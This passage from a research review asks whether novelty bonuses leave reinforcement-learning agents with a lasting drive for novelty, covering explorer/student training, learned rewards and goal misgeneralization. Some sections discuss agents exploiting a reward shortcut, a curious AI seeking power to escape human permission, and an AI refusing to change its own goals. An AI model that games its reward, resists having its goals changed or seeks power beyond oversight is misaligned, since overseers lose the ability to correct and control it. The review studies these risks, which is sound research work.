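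Two recent studies of language-model agents compare training with and without a novelty reward. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent had to mix paints in a simulated laboratory. Without a novelty reward, its score levelled off at a lower level. Replacing the paper's own novelty reward with RND made little difference to the final result.

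*What You Think is What You See* (2026) trained agents that use both images and text. A moderate weight on curiosity worked best, while a larger one distracted the agent from its task. Resets kept the curiosity reward from fading too early, as in C-BET. Neither comparison involved removing the reward from a model that had already learned from it.

Punjwani and Goldblum came closer to this with their separate explorer and student models, of which only the explorer received the novelty bonus. The explorer earns

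reward = correctness + λ × novelty (for correct answers only) − length penalty

where correctness is +1 or −1. The length penalty is at most 1, so a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, however large λ is. From the explorer's correct answers, the software discards unfinished and repetitive ones and keeps the shortest remaining answer to each problem, up to 500 in total. The student starts from the same model as the explorer and imitates these answers before its own reinforcement learning.

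The full method repeats this over several rounds, with several explorers in each. Every new explorer starts as a copy of the latest student, and λ falls from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds. The table shows the model's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with one attempt per problem.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 43.4% | 61.1% | 28.0% |
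| Correctness only | 45.6% | 62.6% | 29.6% |
| Correctness only, four times as long | 47.3% | 63.6% | 30.9% |
| Correctness plus novelty in one model | 45.1% | 62.2% | 29.2% |
| Student after one round | 48.9% | 64.7% | 32.2% |
| Student after several rounds | 51.8% | 66.5% | 34.8% |

On one set of competition problems, the smallest model scored 50.1% when trained on correctness alone and 52.8% when trained as a student. Leaving out either the filtering or the student's final stage of reinforcement learning lowered the student's score to 49.8%.

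The student also kept some of the explorer's variety. Punjwani and Goldblum grouped the smallest model's answers by approach and divided the number of groups by the number of answers. This ratio was 0.100 for the original model, 0.096 after training on correctness alone, 0.120 for the student after one round and 0.143 after several. The extra variety therefore remained after reinforcement learning with no novelty reward, although that stage lasted only 100 steps in total.

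A stronger bonus didn't always pass on more variety. The next table shows the average number of different final answers the smallest model gave to each competition problem. The original model averaged 8.9.

| Novelty weight λ | Explorer | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 12.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 14.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 16.3 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 23.6 | 7.9 |

With λ at 2, the explorer gave far more distinct answers than the original model, but its student gave fewer. Having more distinct answers isn't necessarily better, since each of these problems has only one correct answer.

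The model's answers vary in this way because it gives several approaches a reasonable probability, which isn't the same as seeking novelty. It writes each answer without seeing the others, so it can't favour approaches it hasn't used yet. A test of novelty-seeking would have to show the model its earlier attempts and check whether it then favoured a different approach, even when repeating one would work just as well.

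Besides damaging general knowledge, as described earlier, the bonus usually made a model's written reasoning less likely to support its final answer. Punjwani and Goldblum found that this effect was mild by the final round. The students showed little of the damage and remained more accurate than the original model even when λ was very large.

### Further training without the bonus

Tests of frozen policies, such as those in C-BET and ExpGen, show that exploring behaviour can carry over to new places, but they don't show whether it would survive if the agent kept learning without the bonus. To test that, a researcher would have to remove the bonus, continue training the same network on task reward, and measure during that training whether the agent still preferred unfamiliar things. Comparing it with an agent trained without a bonus from the start would show how much of that preference came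 from the task.

A limited search found no experiment that keeps training an exploring agent without its bonus and measures whether it still seeks novelty, though one may exist. Forbes and colleagues kept training an agent after its RND bonus had faded to zero, but they tracked its score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, not its preference for novelty. Parisi and colleagues continued training with task reward but kept the exploring policy fixed. Punjwani and Goldblum trained their students without a bonus, but those students had only imitated a model that received one.

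Researchers also haven't settled how a bonus should change during training. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as a gap in earlier work and searches for better schedules using an evolutionary method.

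## Novelty-seeking learned from task reward alone

Task reward alone can teach an agent to explore. Agents that have never received a novelty bonus are therefore a useful comparison for bonus-trained agents that keep exploring after the bonus stops.

### When exploring pays for itself

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. The first always gives 6 points. The agent has never tried the second, which is equally likely to give 10 points on every pull or nothing on every pull. An agent with a single pull should choose the first lever, because the second gives 5 points on average. An agent with ten pulls should start with the second lever, stay with it if it gives 10 and otherwise switch to the first. Its expected total is 5 + 9 × 8 = 77, compared with 60 if it never tries the second lever.

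Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions under which an agent trained only on task reward will learn to explore. The environment must stay the same long enough for early discoveries to be useful later. The agent must be able to remember those discoveries. Training must also credit actions for rewards that arrive in later episodes, because an agent that counts only its immediate reward will undervalue exploration.

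They tested this with Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards, and it took the action with the highest estimate. One task had three levers, each with an unknown probability of giving a reward. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole and gets more reward for reaching it quickly. After each episode, the software switched to a new environment with probability 1/n, so each environment lasted n episodes on average.

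In the table below, 0 is the average score of an agent that acts at random and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the best actions. In the full version, n was 30 and the record held 1,024 tokens (the units in which a language model reads its input).

| Version | Three levers | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| New environment after each episode on average (n = 1) | 0.043 | −0.050 |
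| Very short memory (32 tokens for levers, 64 for Frozen Lake) | −0.052 | −0.001 |
| No credit for later episodes | no appreciable loss | 0.408 |

Without a recurring environment or enough memory, the agent did no better than chance. Scores rose as environments lasted longer. With the levers, the agent scored 0.325 when each environment lasted three episodes on average and 0.509 when it lasted ten. More memory usually helped too, although with the levers the agent scored higher with a record of 256 tokens (0.792) than with the full 1,024.

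Removing credit for later episodes had a smaller effect, which surprised Rentschler and Roberts. They suggest that the network was approximating Thompson sampling, a form of the stochastic optimism described earlier, in which an agent acts on random draws of values that fit its data. Such an agent sometimes tries an uncertain lever even though it seeks only immediate reward. The network has no built-in source of such draws, but its estimates may vary with incidental details of its record. Its choices among the levers did start out varied and become more predictable with experience. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have no theory to support this explanation. If it is right, the agent tried unfamiliar levers because its estimates were erratic, and it gained information only as a side effect.

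The evidence that exploration disappeared in the other two cases is also indirect, because Rentschler and Roberts measured exploration mainly by reward. If the levers change after every pull, nothing the agent learns can help it, so it would score close to zero however often it tried new levers. An agent with a very short memory could also keep exploring but forget the results. The scores show that exploring no longer increased reward, which is a good reason to expect that training would not teach it.

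For the full version, they also recorded where the agent went. In one 16-cell grid, agents spent about 9% of their steps in holes during the first three episodes and 0.2% from the eighth episode on, as they settled on routes to the goal. Some agents never found the goal. Others found it early by chance and then stopped exploring, as one would expect if exploring was only a means to reach it.

The agents had outside help with exploration. Rentschler and Roberts generated all the training data with random actions and filled the agent's record with random experience before each test. The network learned how to explore a new environment from task reward alone, but it did not have to find the rewarding behaviour for itself during training.

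### An object that opens a richer room

The 2026 poster abstract *Towards a Unified Framework for Investigating Intrinsic Motivation in Artificial and Human Agents* describes a more specific test of whether agents can come to like something that gives no reward. *Posters* (2026), the poster list of the Barcelona neuroscience conference BARCCSYN, lists Daniele Tirinnanzi of the research institute SISSA as the presenter.

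The agents collected rewards in a grid world with two rooms joined by a corridor. They started in the poorer room, which also contained an object. Visiting the object earned no reward but gave access to the richer room. The object's appearance and position changed from trial to trial, so an agent could not succeed by learning a fixed appearance or location. Both recurrent networks and feedforward networks, which have no memory of earlier steps, learned the task and became attracted to the object. The abstract calls this attraction an intrinsic preference for an unrewarding item.

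However, the agent may be attracted to objects in general rather than to new ones. The abstract mentions only one object in the starting room, so an agent could succeed by approaching any object, even a familiar one. Offering a familiar object and a new one together, with only the new one opening the other room, would distinguish these two explanations.

The attraction also doesn't have to be intrinsic. An agent that cares only about reward should visit the object as long as it opens the richer room. The abstract reports no test in which the object stopped unlocking anything. Such a test would show whether the agents had acquired a habit or were still using a means to an end. As described in the first section, an animal's secondary rewards lose their pull when the primary reward stops following them, and the agents' attraction might fade in the same way with further training. The agents would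 need to keep learning during the test, since a frozen feedforward network would go on visiting the object whether or not it served any purpose. The abstract gives no numbers, and no full paper seems to have appeared. The researchers plan to run the same task with people.

### Letting a search choose the reward

In these experiments, the agent's reward was the designer's goal, and novelty or the object was a means of reaching it. Another approach is to let an outer process choose the agent's reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, modelled this on evolution. They define the best reward function as

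r\* = the r that maximizes the average of F(h)

where h is the whole life of an agent that learns from reward r, and F is the fitness of that life, such as the amount of food eaten. The average covers all the environments in which the agent might find itself. The outer search looks for a reward that works across these environments, and each agent learns how to earn that reward in its own.

Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions on agents in a grid with two boxes. A closed box could contain food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step right after opening the box. Each agent ran for 20,000 steps, and food appeared only in the second half. The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.05 on most steps but −0.01 when a box was half open, so opening boxes was worthwhile even when they were empty. Agents with this reward practised on empty boxes and were ready when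 the food appeared. Agents whose reward depended only on eating had to learn afterwards that boxes led to food.

Some reward functions kept the boxes open even more often, but their agents ate less. In a second experiment, thirst prevented agents from eating, although drinking added nothing to fitness directly. Every reward function that did better than rewarding food alone penalized thirst, but too large a penalty also reduced eating, because agents stayed at the water.

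The searched reward for boxes favours a kind of action, whereas a later experiment by Singh and colleagues comes closer to novelty. A simulated bird looked for a worm at the ends of three corridors. It could see the worm only when it was in the same place. After the bird ate it, a new worm appeared in one of the other two corridors. The search could reward eating and could also reward actions the bird had not taken recently in its current state. It settled on

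reward = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. An action it has not taken for ten steps earns about 0.89, six times as much as a worm. Yet birds with this reward ate 409 worms on average in 10,000 steps. Birds that acted at random ate about 61, and birds rewarded only for eating ate about one.

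The birds rewarded only for eating did so badly because they planned as if their current observation told them everything relevant, so they expected food where they had found it before and got stuck. The large reward for actions they had not taken recently made up for this, and it never faded, because the worm kept moving. A potential-based bonus could not have done this, since learning eventually cancels its effect. A bird that could remember which corridors it had checked might not have needed such a reward. The researchers also supplied the measure of recency themselves, so the search determined only how much weight to give it.

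### A learned reward that stops paying for novelty

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced the search through a list of candidates with a neural network that computes the reward. The network is recurrent and receives the agent's entire history, including earlier episodes. Training has two levels:

1. A new agent starts with a random policy and learns from the network's reward alone.
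2. The software calculates how a small change in that reward would have changed the agent's learning, and adjusts the reward network to increase the task reward the agent collects over its whole lifetime.

In the Empty Rooms environment, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The reward network learned to reward visits to places the agent had not yet been. Once the agent found the goal, the network rewarded it for returning and stopped encouraging exploration. New agents learned faster with this reward than with the task reward alone or with a count bonus added to it. The count bonus and ICM, the curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues, kept encouraging exploration after there was nothing left to find.

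The learned reward also encouraged exploration selectively. In another environment, the values of three objects changed from one lifetime to the next. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. All three values were uncertain, but B could never be the best choice. The learned reward led agents to try A and C, then return to whichever was better. It discouraged them from visiting B throughout, whereas an ordinary novelty bonus would have rewarded visits to B as well.

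When A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward turned negative for the agent's usual choice a few episodes before each swap. This made the agent's behaviour more varied and helped it adapt to the swap. Such timing requires a record of the past, and reward networks given only the current step performed much worse.

Because the knowledge was in the reward, agents quite different from the original ones could also learn from it. The reward still worked when Zheng and colleagues reversed the movement controls, added diagonal moves or replaced the original learning algorithm with Q-learning. Policies carried over from earlier lifetimes did poorly with reversed controls, though one method that carried over a policy learned better than new agents using the reward when the controls stayed the same.

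In Empty Rooms, the outer process rewarded the agent for novelty itself because seeking novelty led to the goal, and stopped rewarding it when it no longer did. This depended on training on many lifetimes that each had exactly one goal. If a second goal had appeared later, the same reward would presumably have kept agents from looking for it.

### Transfer and a shortcut

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested how a searched reward performs in situations that the search did not include. The agents trained with PPO on task reward plus a reward for relieving four artificial "needs". The events that relieved them were seeing a new view, picking something up, putting it down, and opening or closing something. Each need h was a number between 0 and 1 that started every episode at 0.5. The added reward at each step was the fall in

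V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

The search set the four weights, how much each event lowered its need, and how quickly the need grew back. It used two MiniGrid tasks with a key and a door. Metoyer then trained new agents on these tasks and on a third, KeyCorridor, which had several doors and was not used in the search. The table shows the success rate averaged over all of training, for 20 runs of each kind.

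| Added reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Episodic novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best reward from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Best reward from evolutionary search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The reward from the evolutionary search transferred well, though the hand-designed one did better on the new task. Both kinds of reward encouraged exploring, but the comparison was uneven because on KeyCorridor the hand-designed reward counted only key pickups and openings of the locked door, while the searched rewards had to use general events.

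The reward found by the evolutionary search includes more than novelty. The first new view in an episode adds about 0.14, while the first pickup, drop and toggle together add about 0.50. Only the need for new views builds up again after it is met. Metoyer did not test the reward without its novelty component, so the results do not show how much that component contributed.

Metoyer then added a free action that set all four needs to zero. Using it on the first step earns about 0.64, the most added reward an agent can get in an episode. New agents trained on DoorKey with this shortcut had an average success rate of 0.136, compared with 0.829 without the shortcut and 0.286 with no added reward. They collected almost all the reward available for relieving needs, but that reward no longer led them to keys and doors. Late in training they used the reset on only 7.9% of steps, less often than if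 they had chosen actions at random, and the rest of their behaviour was still fairly random.

The shortcut never came up during the search, so nothing in the search favored rewards that would withstand it. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for the search. Metoyer's earlier paper, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), found the same weakness in a hand-designed reward, even though those agents would have received more total reward by solving the task. In that study, a modest penalty for using the reset was enough to get the agents solving the task again.

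## Whether learned novelty-seeking becomes a drive of its own

An agent may keep exploring after its novelty bonus stops out of habit, because exploring still helps with its task, or because it has acquired a drive. A drive is a lasting tendency to pursue something across situations, even when doing so loses the agent some task reward. These explanations are hard to tell apart while exploring helps with the task, because the agent would explore in all three cases.

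### Four tests of a drive

An agent has a drive for novelty if it passes four tests:

1. It keeps seeking novelty after the bonus stops.
2. It also seeks novelty in kinds of situation that it did not meet in training.
3. It gives up task reward to do so.
4. It continues even when it knows that what it finds will be useless.

The last two tests resemble a strict definition of curiosity from animal research. According to *Comparative curiosity*, a paper on great apes and children, some researchers call an animal curious only if it gives up rewards for information it can't use, and gives up more when there is more to learn. An ape that tries an unfamiliar food doesn't meet this definition, because it gives up no reward and learns something useful about the food.

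*To know or not to know?*, a review of curiosity in animals, describes how researchers test for an interest in useless information. An animal chooses between two options that each lead, after a short delay such as ten seconds, to either a large reward or nothing. One option immediately signals the outcome, while the other leaves the animal uncertain until the delay ends. The animal can't use the signal to get more reward, so if it prefers the informative option, it must have some other reason.

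The corridor with the window could serve the same purpose for an artificial agent. When the left door gave 12 points, seeing what was behind the right door was of no use to the agent. A researcher could remove the bonus, let the agent learn how many points each door gives, and vary how many points it loses by looking. If the agent still gave up half a point for the view, it would pass every test but the second. The agent should learn about the doors through its memory, with its weights frozen, because further training could erase the preference before the researcher measured it.

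### Three hard cases

| Agent | Continues without a bonus | Extends to new kinds of situation | Costs task reward | Continues when known to be useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has leftover value at one room | Yes, if frozen | No | Yes | Can't learn that it is useless |
| Likes keys | Yes | Only to new mazes | Yes | Unknown |
| Plans to gather information | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The first agent assigns a high value to one room that used to be new. If the designer freezes its policy, it will keep making detours to that room but won't seek out unfamiliar ones, so it has a habit rather than a drive for novelty.

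In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and only chests gave a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. New mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 100-step delay would reduce the value of that chest's reward from 1 to 0.37. Sometimes the agent tried to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory and left the remaining chests unopened.

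The agent shows what could be called generalized instrumental value. It learned to value keys in situations where they were useful, then valued them in situations where they may have served no purpose. This preference may be limited to keys, as Langosco and colleagues did not test whether the agent would also collect other tools for opening things. The fourth test is also unresolved, because the frozen agent had no memory and could not learn that spare keys were useless.

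The third agent is the ideal explorer from the section on the value of information. It looks through the window only when looking raises its expected task reward. It explores in many kinds of new situations without a drive for novelty.

### The argument in five steps

The argument that a novelty bonus creates a drive has five premises:

1. The bonus raises the value of unvisited states.
2. The network represents unfamiliarity as a general feature.
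3. Value attaches to that feature and not to particular places.
4. This value survives the end of the bonus.
5. The agent then treats novelty as an end and not as a means.

The conclusion requires all five to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be about 33%.

The first premise, that the bonus raises the value of unvisited states, holds for some networks but not others. The bonus does raise the value of states the agent has reached and, through bootstrapping, of the paths leading to them. Its effect on unvisited states depends on how the network generalizes, and in the maze used to test OPIQ, a count bonus alone was not enough.

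**The network represents unfamiliarity.** A policy needs some record of the past to recognize what is new. Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that count bonuses, like some others, depend on information the agent normally can't see. An RND bonus, for example, depends on the weights of the predictor network, which change throughout training. An RND agent with memory would have to work out from its own experience roughly what the predictor has learned.

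Their agents used visit counts when given them as input, which shows that a network can act on a record of novelty, but not that it will build one. A researcher could look for such a record by training a small classifier to tell from a recurrent network's internal activity whether the agent has already seen its current location, then testing the classifier in new mazes. It is more plausible that language models have a record of novelty, because their input often includes a written history of what they have done.

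The agents that followed false visit counts show that an agent can learn to value a general sign of novelty. But in many environments, new places also have simpler signs, such as closed doors, and the network may learn to value those instead. It is hard to predict which feature a network will learn to value. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although the designer might have meant it to look for lines.

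Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain when training can leave an agent pursuing a substitute for novelty. Suppose the highest possible score is 1 point and closed doors lead to unfamiliar rooms in 99% of training levels. An agent that heads for doors instead of novelty loses points only in the other 1%, and at most 1 point in each, so its average loss is at most 0.01. If training stops once an agent's average score is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce an agent that seeks only doors.

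A few counterexamples during training can make an agent much better at pursuing the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level in the game *CoinRun*, the agent learned to run right and often ignored coins in other places. When they put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. They prove that an ideal version of this training prevents the agent from pursuing the wrong goal. Existing versions reduce the problem but don't always eliminate it.

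High value estimates for unfamiliar states would not prove that an agent seeks novelty for its own sake either, because its policy could be pursuing something else. PPO trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate values, and the two can learn different things. In *CoinRun*, the value estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall.

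A learned preference for novelty survives the end of the bonus if the policy is frozen, since the weights no longer change. Further training on the task reward alone should weaken the preference wherever it lowers that reward. If such situations are rare, the preference could last, just as an agent might keep heading for doors if doing so rarely lowered its reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives a comparable example. Agents collected apples and could pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact and then disappeared. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in longer episodes, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included situations with no monsters left, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

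A preference for novelty may be easier to remove. When rewards are discounted, almost any unnecessary detour lowers the return by delaying the task reward, so ordinary training would often discourage the preference. The case that novelty-seeking outlasts the bonus is therefore much stronger for agents that designers stop training than for agents that continue to learn.

Novelty then becomes an end. People may have gone through a similar change. *Metacognition of curiosity* defines curiosity as a desire for information that brings no immediate tangible benefit, and suggests that people may acquire this desire, through evolution or during their own development, because information is generally useful. The key-seeking agent shows that a network can also keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful.

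However, an agent that pursues useless keys may just be overestimating how useful they are. In that case it still treats keys as a means, and it should stop pursuing them once it learns that spare keys open nothing. Only an agent that continued after learning this would pass the fourth test.

It may also be wrong to attribute ends to an agent that only follows a fixed rule. Langosco and colleagues compare how likely an agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal and if it were following a rule. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, compared with 0.07 for one that got stuck. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger, and it can't show whether the agent pursues the goal for its own sake.

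### The debate over whether exploration needs curiosity

Some researchers doubt that an AI needs a drive to explore at all. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that people confuse three things: curiosity we value for its own sake, curiosity as a drive that evolution gave us, and behaviours that help in understanding the world. An AI may need only the behaviours. It could investigate surprises because it has worked out that understanding them will help it reach its goals.

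The writer Gwern made a similar case in a comment under Soares's post, also published on Gwern's website as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. Gwern argues that curiosity emerges only under certain conditions. The environment must be unpredictable, but not so unpredictable that learning is useless. The agent must be able to use what it learns, remember it, and live long enough for the learning to be worth the effort. Robots that share their experience might not need individual curiosity, because each could commit to one hypothesis until it succeeded or failed, and all of them could learn from the result. Gwern also says that an agent trained to explore optimally might look curious to an observer while placing "zero intrinsic value on information", a description that fits the agent that plans to gather information.

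Another commenter objects that Soares doesn't explain how an AI would become capable of such planning. A superintelligent AI could work out when to investigate, but an AI that is still learning benefits from a drive that adds to its reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, similarly considers curiosity "plausibly essential for the AI to work at all", but also dangerous, in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a post about Yann LeCun's AI design. If a curious AI expected people not to give it enough new and interesting things to do, it would have a reason to seek power so that it no longer needed their permission. Byrnes has also suggested that designers could perhaps switch the drive off once an AI was intelligent enough to seek information as a means to its other goals.

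Soares mainly describes what a capable mind needs, while Byrnes and the other commenter discuss how it learns. The experiments give both sides some support. Novelty bonuses helped agents find rewards in *Montezuma's Revenge* that they would otherwise have missed. But Rentschler and Roberts's agents learned to explore from task reward alone, using data from random actions. Gwern points out that an AI may also learn from records of human behaviour and then need to explore less itself.

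Whether an early drive would last matters for the fourth and fifth premises. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that even an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it by calculating the value of information, which would avoid wasting resources on useless discoveries. But the essay concedes that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts and desires about information.

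Another argument in the essay suggests that an AI that values novelty as an end would be less likely to make this replacement. In the essay's example, an AI wants only to make titanium cubes and could change itself to want happiness instead. It refuses because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued novelty for its own sake would not want to give up that drive, since it would then miss discoveries it values. It would have more reason to replace the drive if the drive interfered with something it valued more. None of the bonus-trained agents in earlier sections could edit its own motives, so only further training could change them in this way.

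### What a frozen model lacks

Researchers also disagree about what counts as curiosity. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper, identify four ingredients in earlier work on artificial curiosity:

1. A component that learns to predict the environment.
2. Updates to that component from the current interaction.
3. An intrinsic reward for the resulting improvement.
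4. Actions chosen in relation to that reward.

In open-ended settings, a curious agent must also choose what to predict. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents lack curiosity, because sampling more varied answers from a fixed model doesn't mean the agent is acting to learn.

A frozen language model can have the first two ingredients. Although its weights stay the same, its predictions can improve as observations accumulate in its context, the text it is working from. The paper argues that the model lacks the other two, since it doesn't choose actions by how much they are expected to improve its predictions. It also loses what it has learned once the observations leave its context, unless other software stores it.

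Designers can supply what is missing without changing the weights. Amayuelas and colleagues cite WorldLLM, a system that keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each round of observations, and favours actions whose outcomes it predicts badly. Rewarding actual learning is harder. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) proves that, in general, a frozen model's prediction errors can't give an unbiased measure of learning progress. The errors can approximate one in settings without a sequence of changing states, such as choosing which examples to label.

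A model trained with a novelty bonus and then frozen might still choose unfamiliar things without any current reward for them. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test that helps distinguish this leftover drive from curiosity. A curious agent choosing between two actions with similar task value should prefer the more informative one, and it should lose this preference when researchers disable the intrinsic signal. An agent with a leftover drive could show the same preference, but its bonus would already be gone, so there might be no signal left to disable. Such an agent would have a drive to seek novelty without being curious in the paper's sense.

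Some language-model agents seldom pursue even information that would help them. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions in the agents' environments. In 97.5% of its attempts at AppWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that would return the full solution, but it used the command in only 0.5%. The measurements can't rule out that some agents ignored the solution because copying it looked like cheating. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

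The same study suggests that training on a narrow task can make agents less likely to investigate. A model used the solution at least once in ten attempts on 27% of tasks after fine-tuning on AppWorld's own tasks, and on 42% after fine-tuning on a broader range of terminal tasks. More reasoning had the opposite effect. At its lowest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it found on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 46% at its highest.

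### Resources, access and other means

Agents may also come to value other things that are useful for many tasks, such as money, computing power or access to locked places. Novelty differs from these in two ways that affect how likely agents are to develop a drive for it and what that drive would be like.

Something new loses its novelty when the agent reaches it, but a resource such as a key can still be useful after the agent picks it up. Training with a fading bonus therefore keeps lowering the value of particular things that used to be new, while it can keep confirming that a resource is useful. This makes a lasting drive for resources more likely than one for novelty, so if experiments found no lasting drive for novelty, that would be weak evidence against one for resources.

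But if a drive for novelty did form, the same difference could make it harder to satisfy. An agent that likes keys can collect every key in a maze, while one that likes novelty soon exhausts its surroundings and has to find new ones. This is why Byrnes expects a curious AI to want more freedom. A drive for money or computing power might be just as hard to satisfy, since an agent can always acquire more.

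A drive for novelty is harder to learn than a drive for keys, because the agent can recognize a key on sight but needs some record of what it has seen to recognize novelty. However, a drive for novelty could extend to anything the agent can remember, while a liking for the look of a key might not extend to a password. A drive for novelty would also be easier to block. A designer could erase the agent's memory or mark everything as visited, but couldn't so easily hide resources from an agent that needs them for its work.

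Access has something in common with both. A key looks the same whether or not it is useful, but its usefulness depends on which locks remain. Langosco and colleagues' agent could see the keys and chests on its screen, yet it still collected keys it didn't need. Keys were always scarce in training, so the agent had little reason to compare the number of keys with the number of chests. Including mazes with spare keys could teach it to make that comparison, much as longer episodes taught agents when to stop collecting shields.
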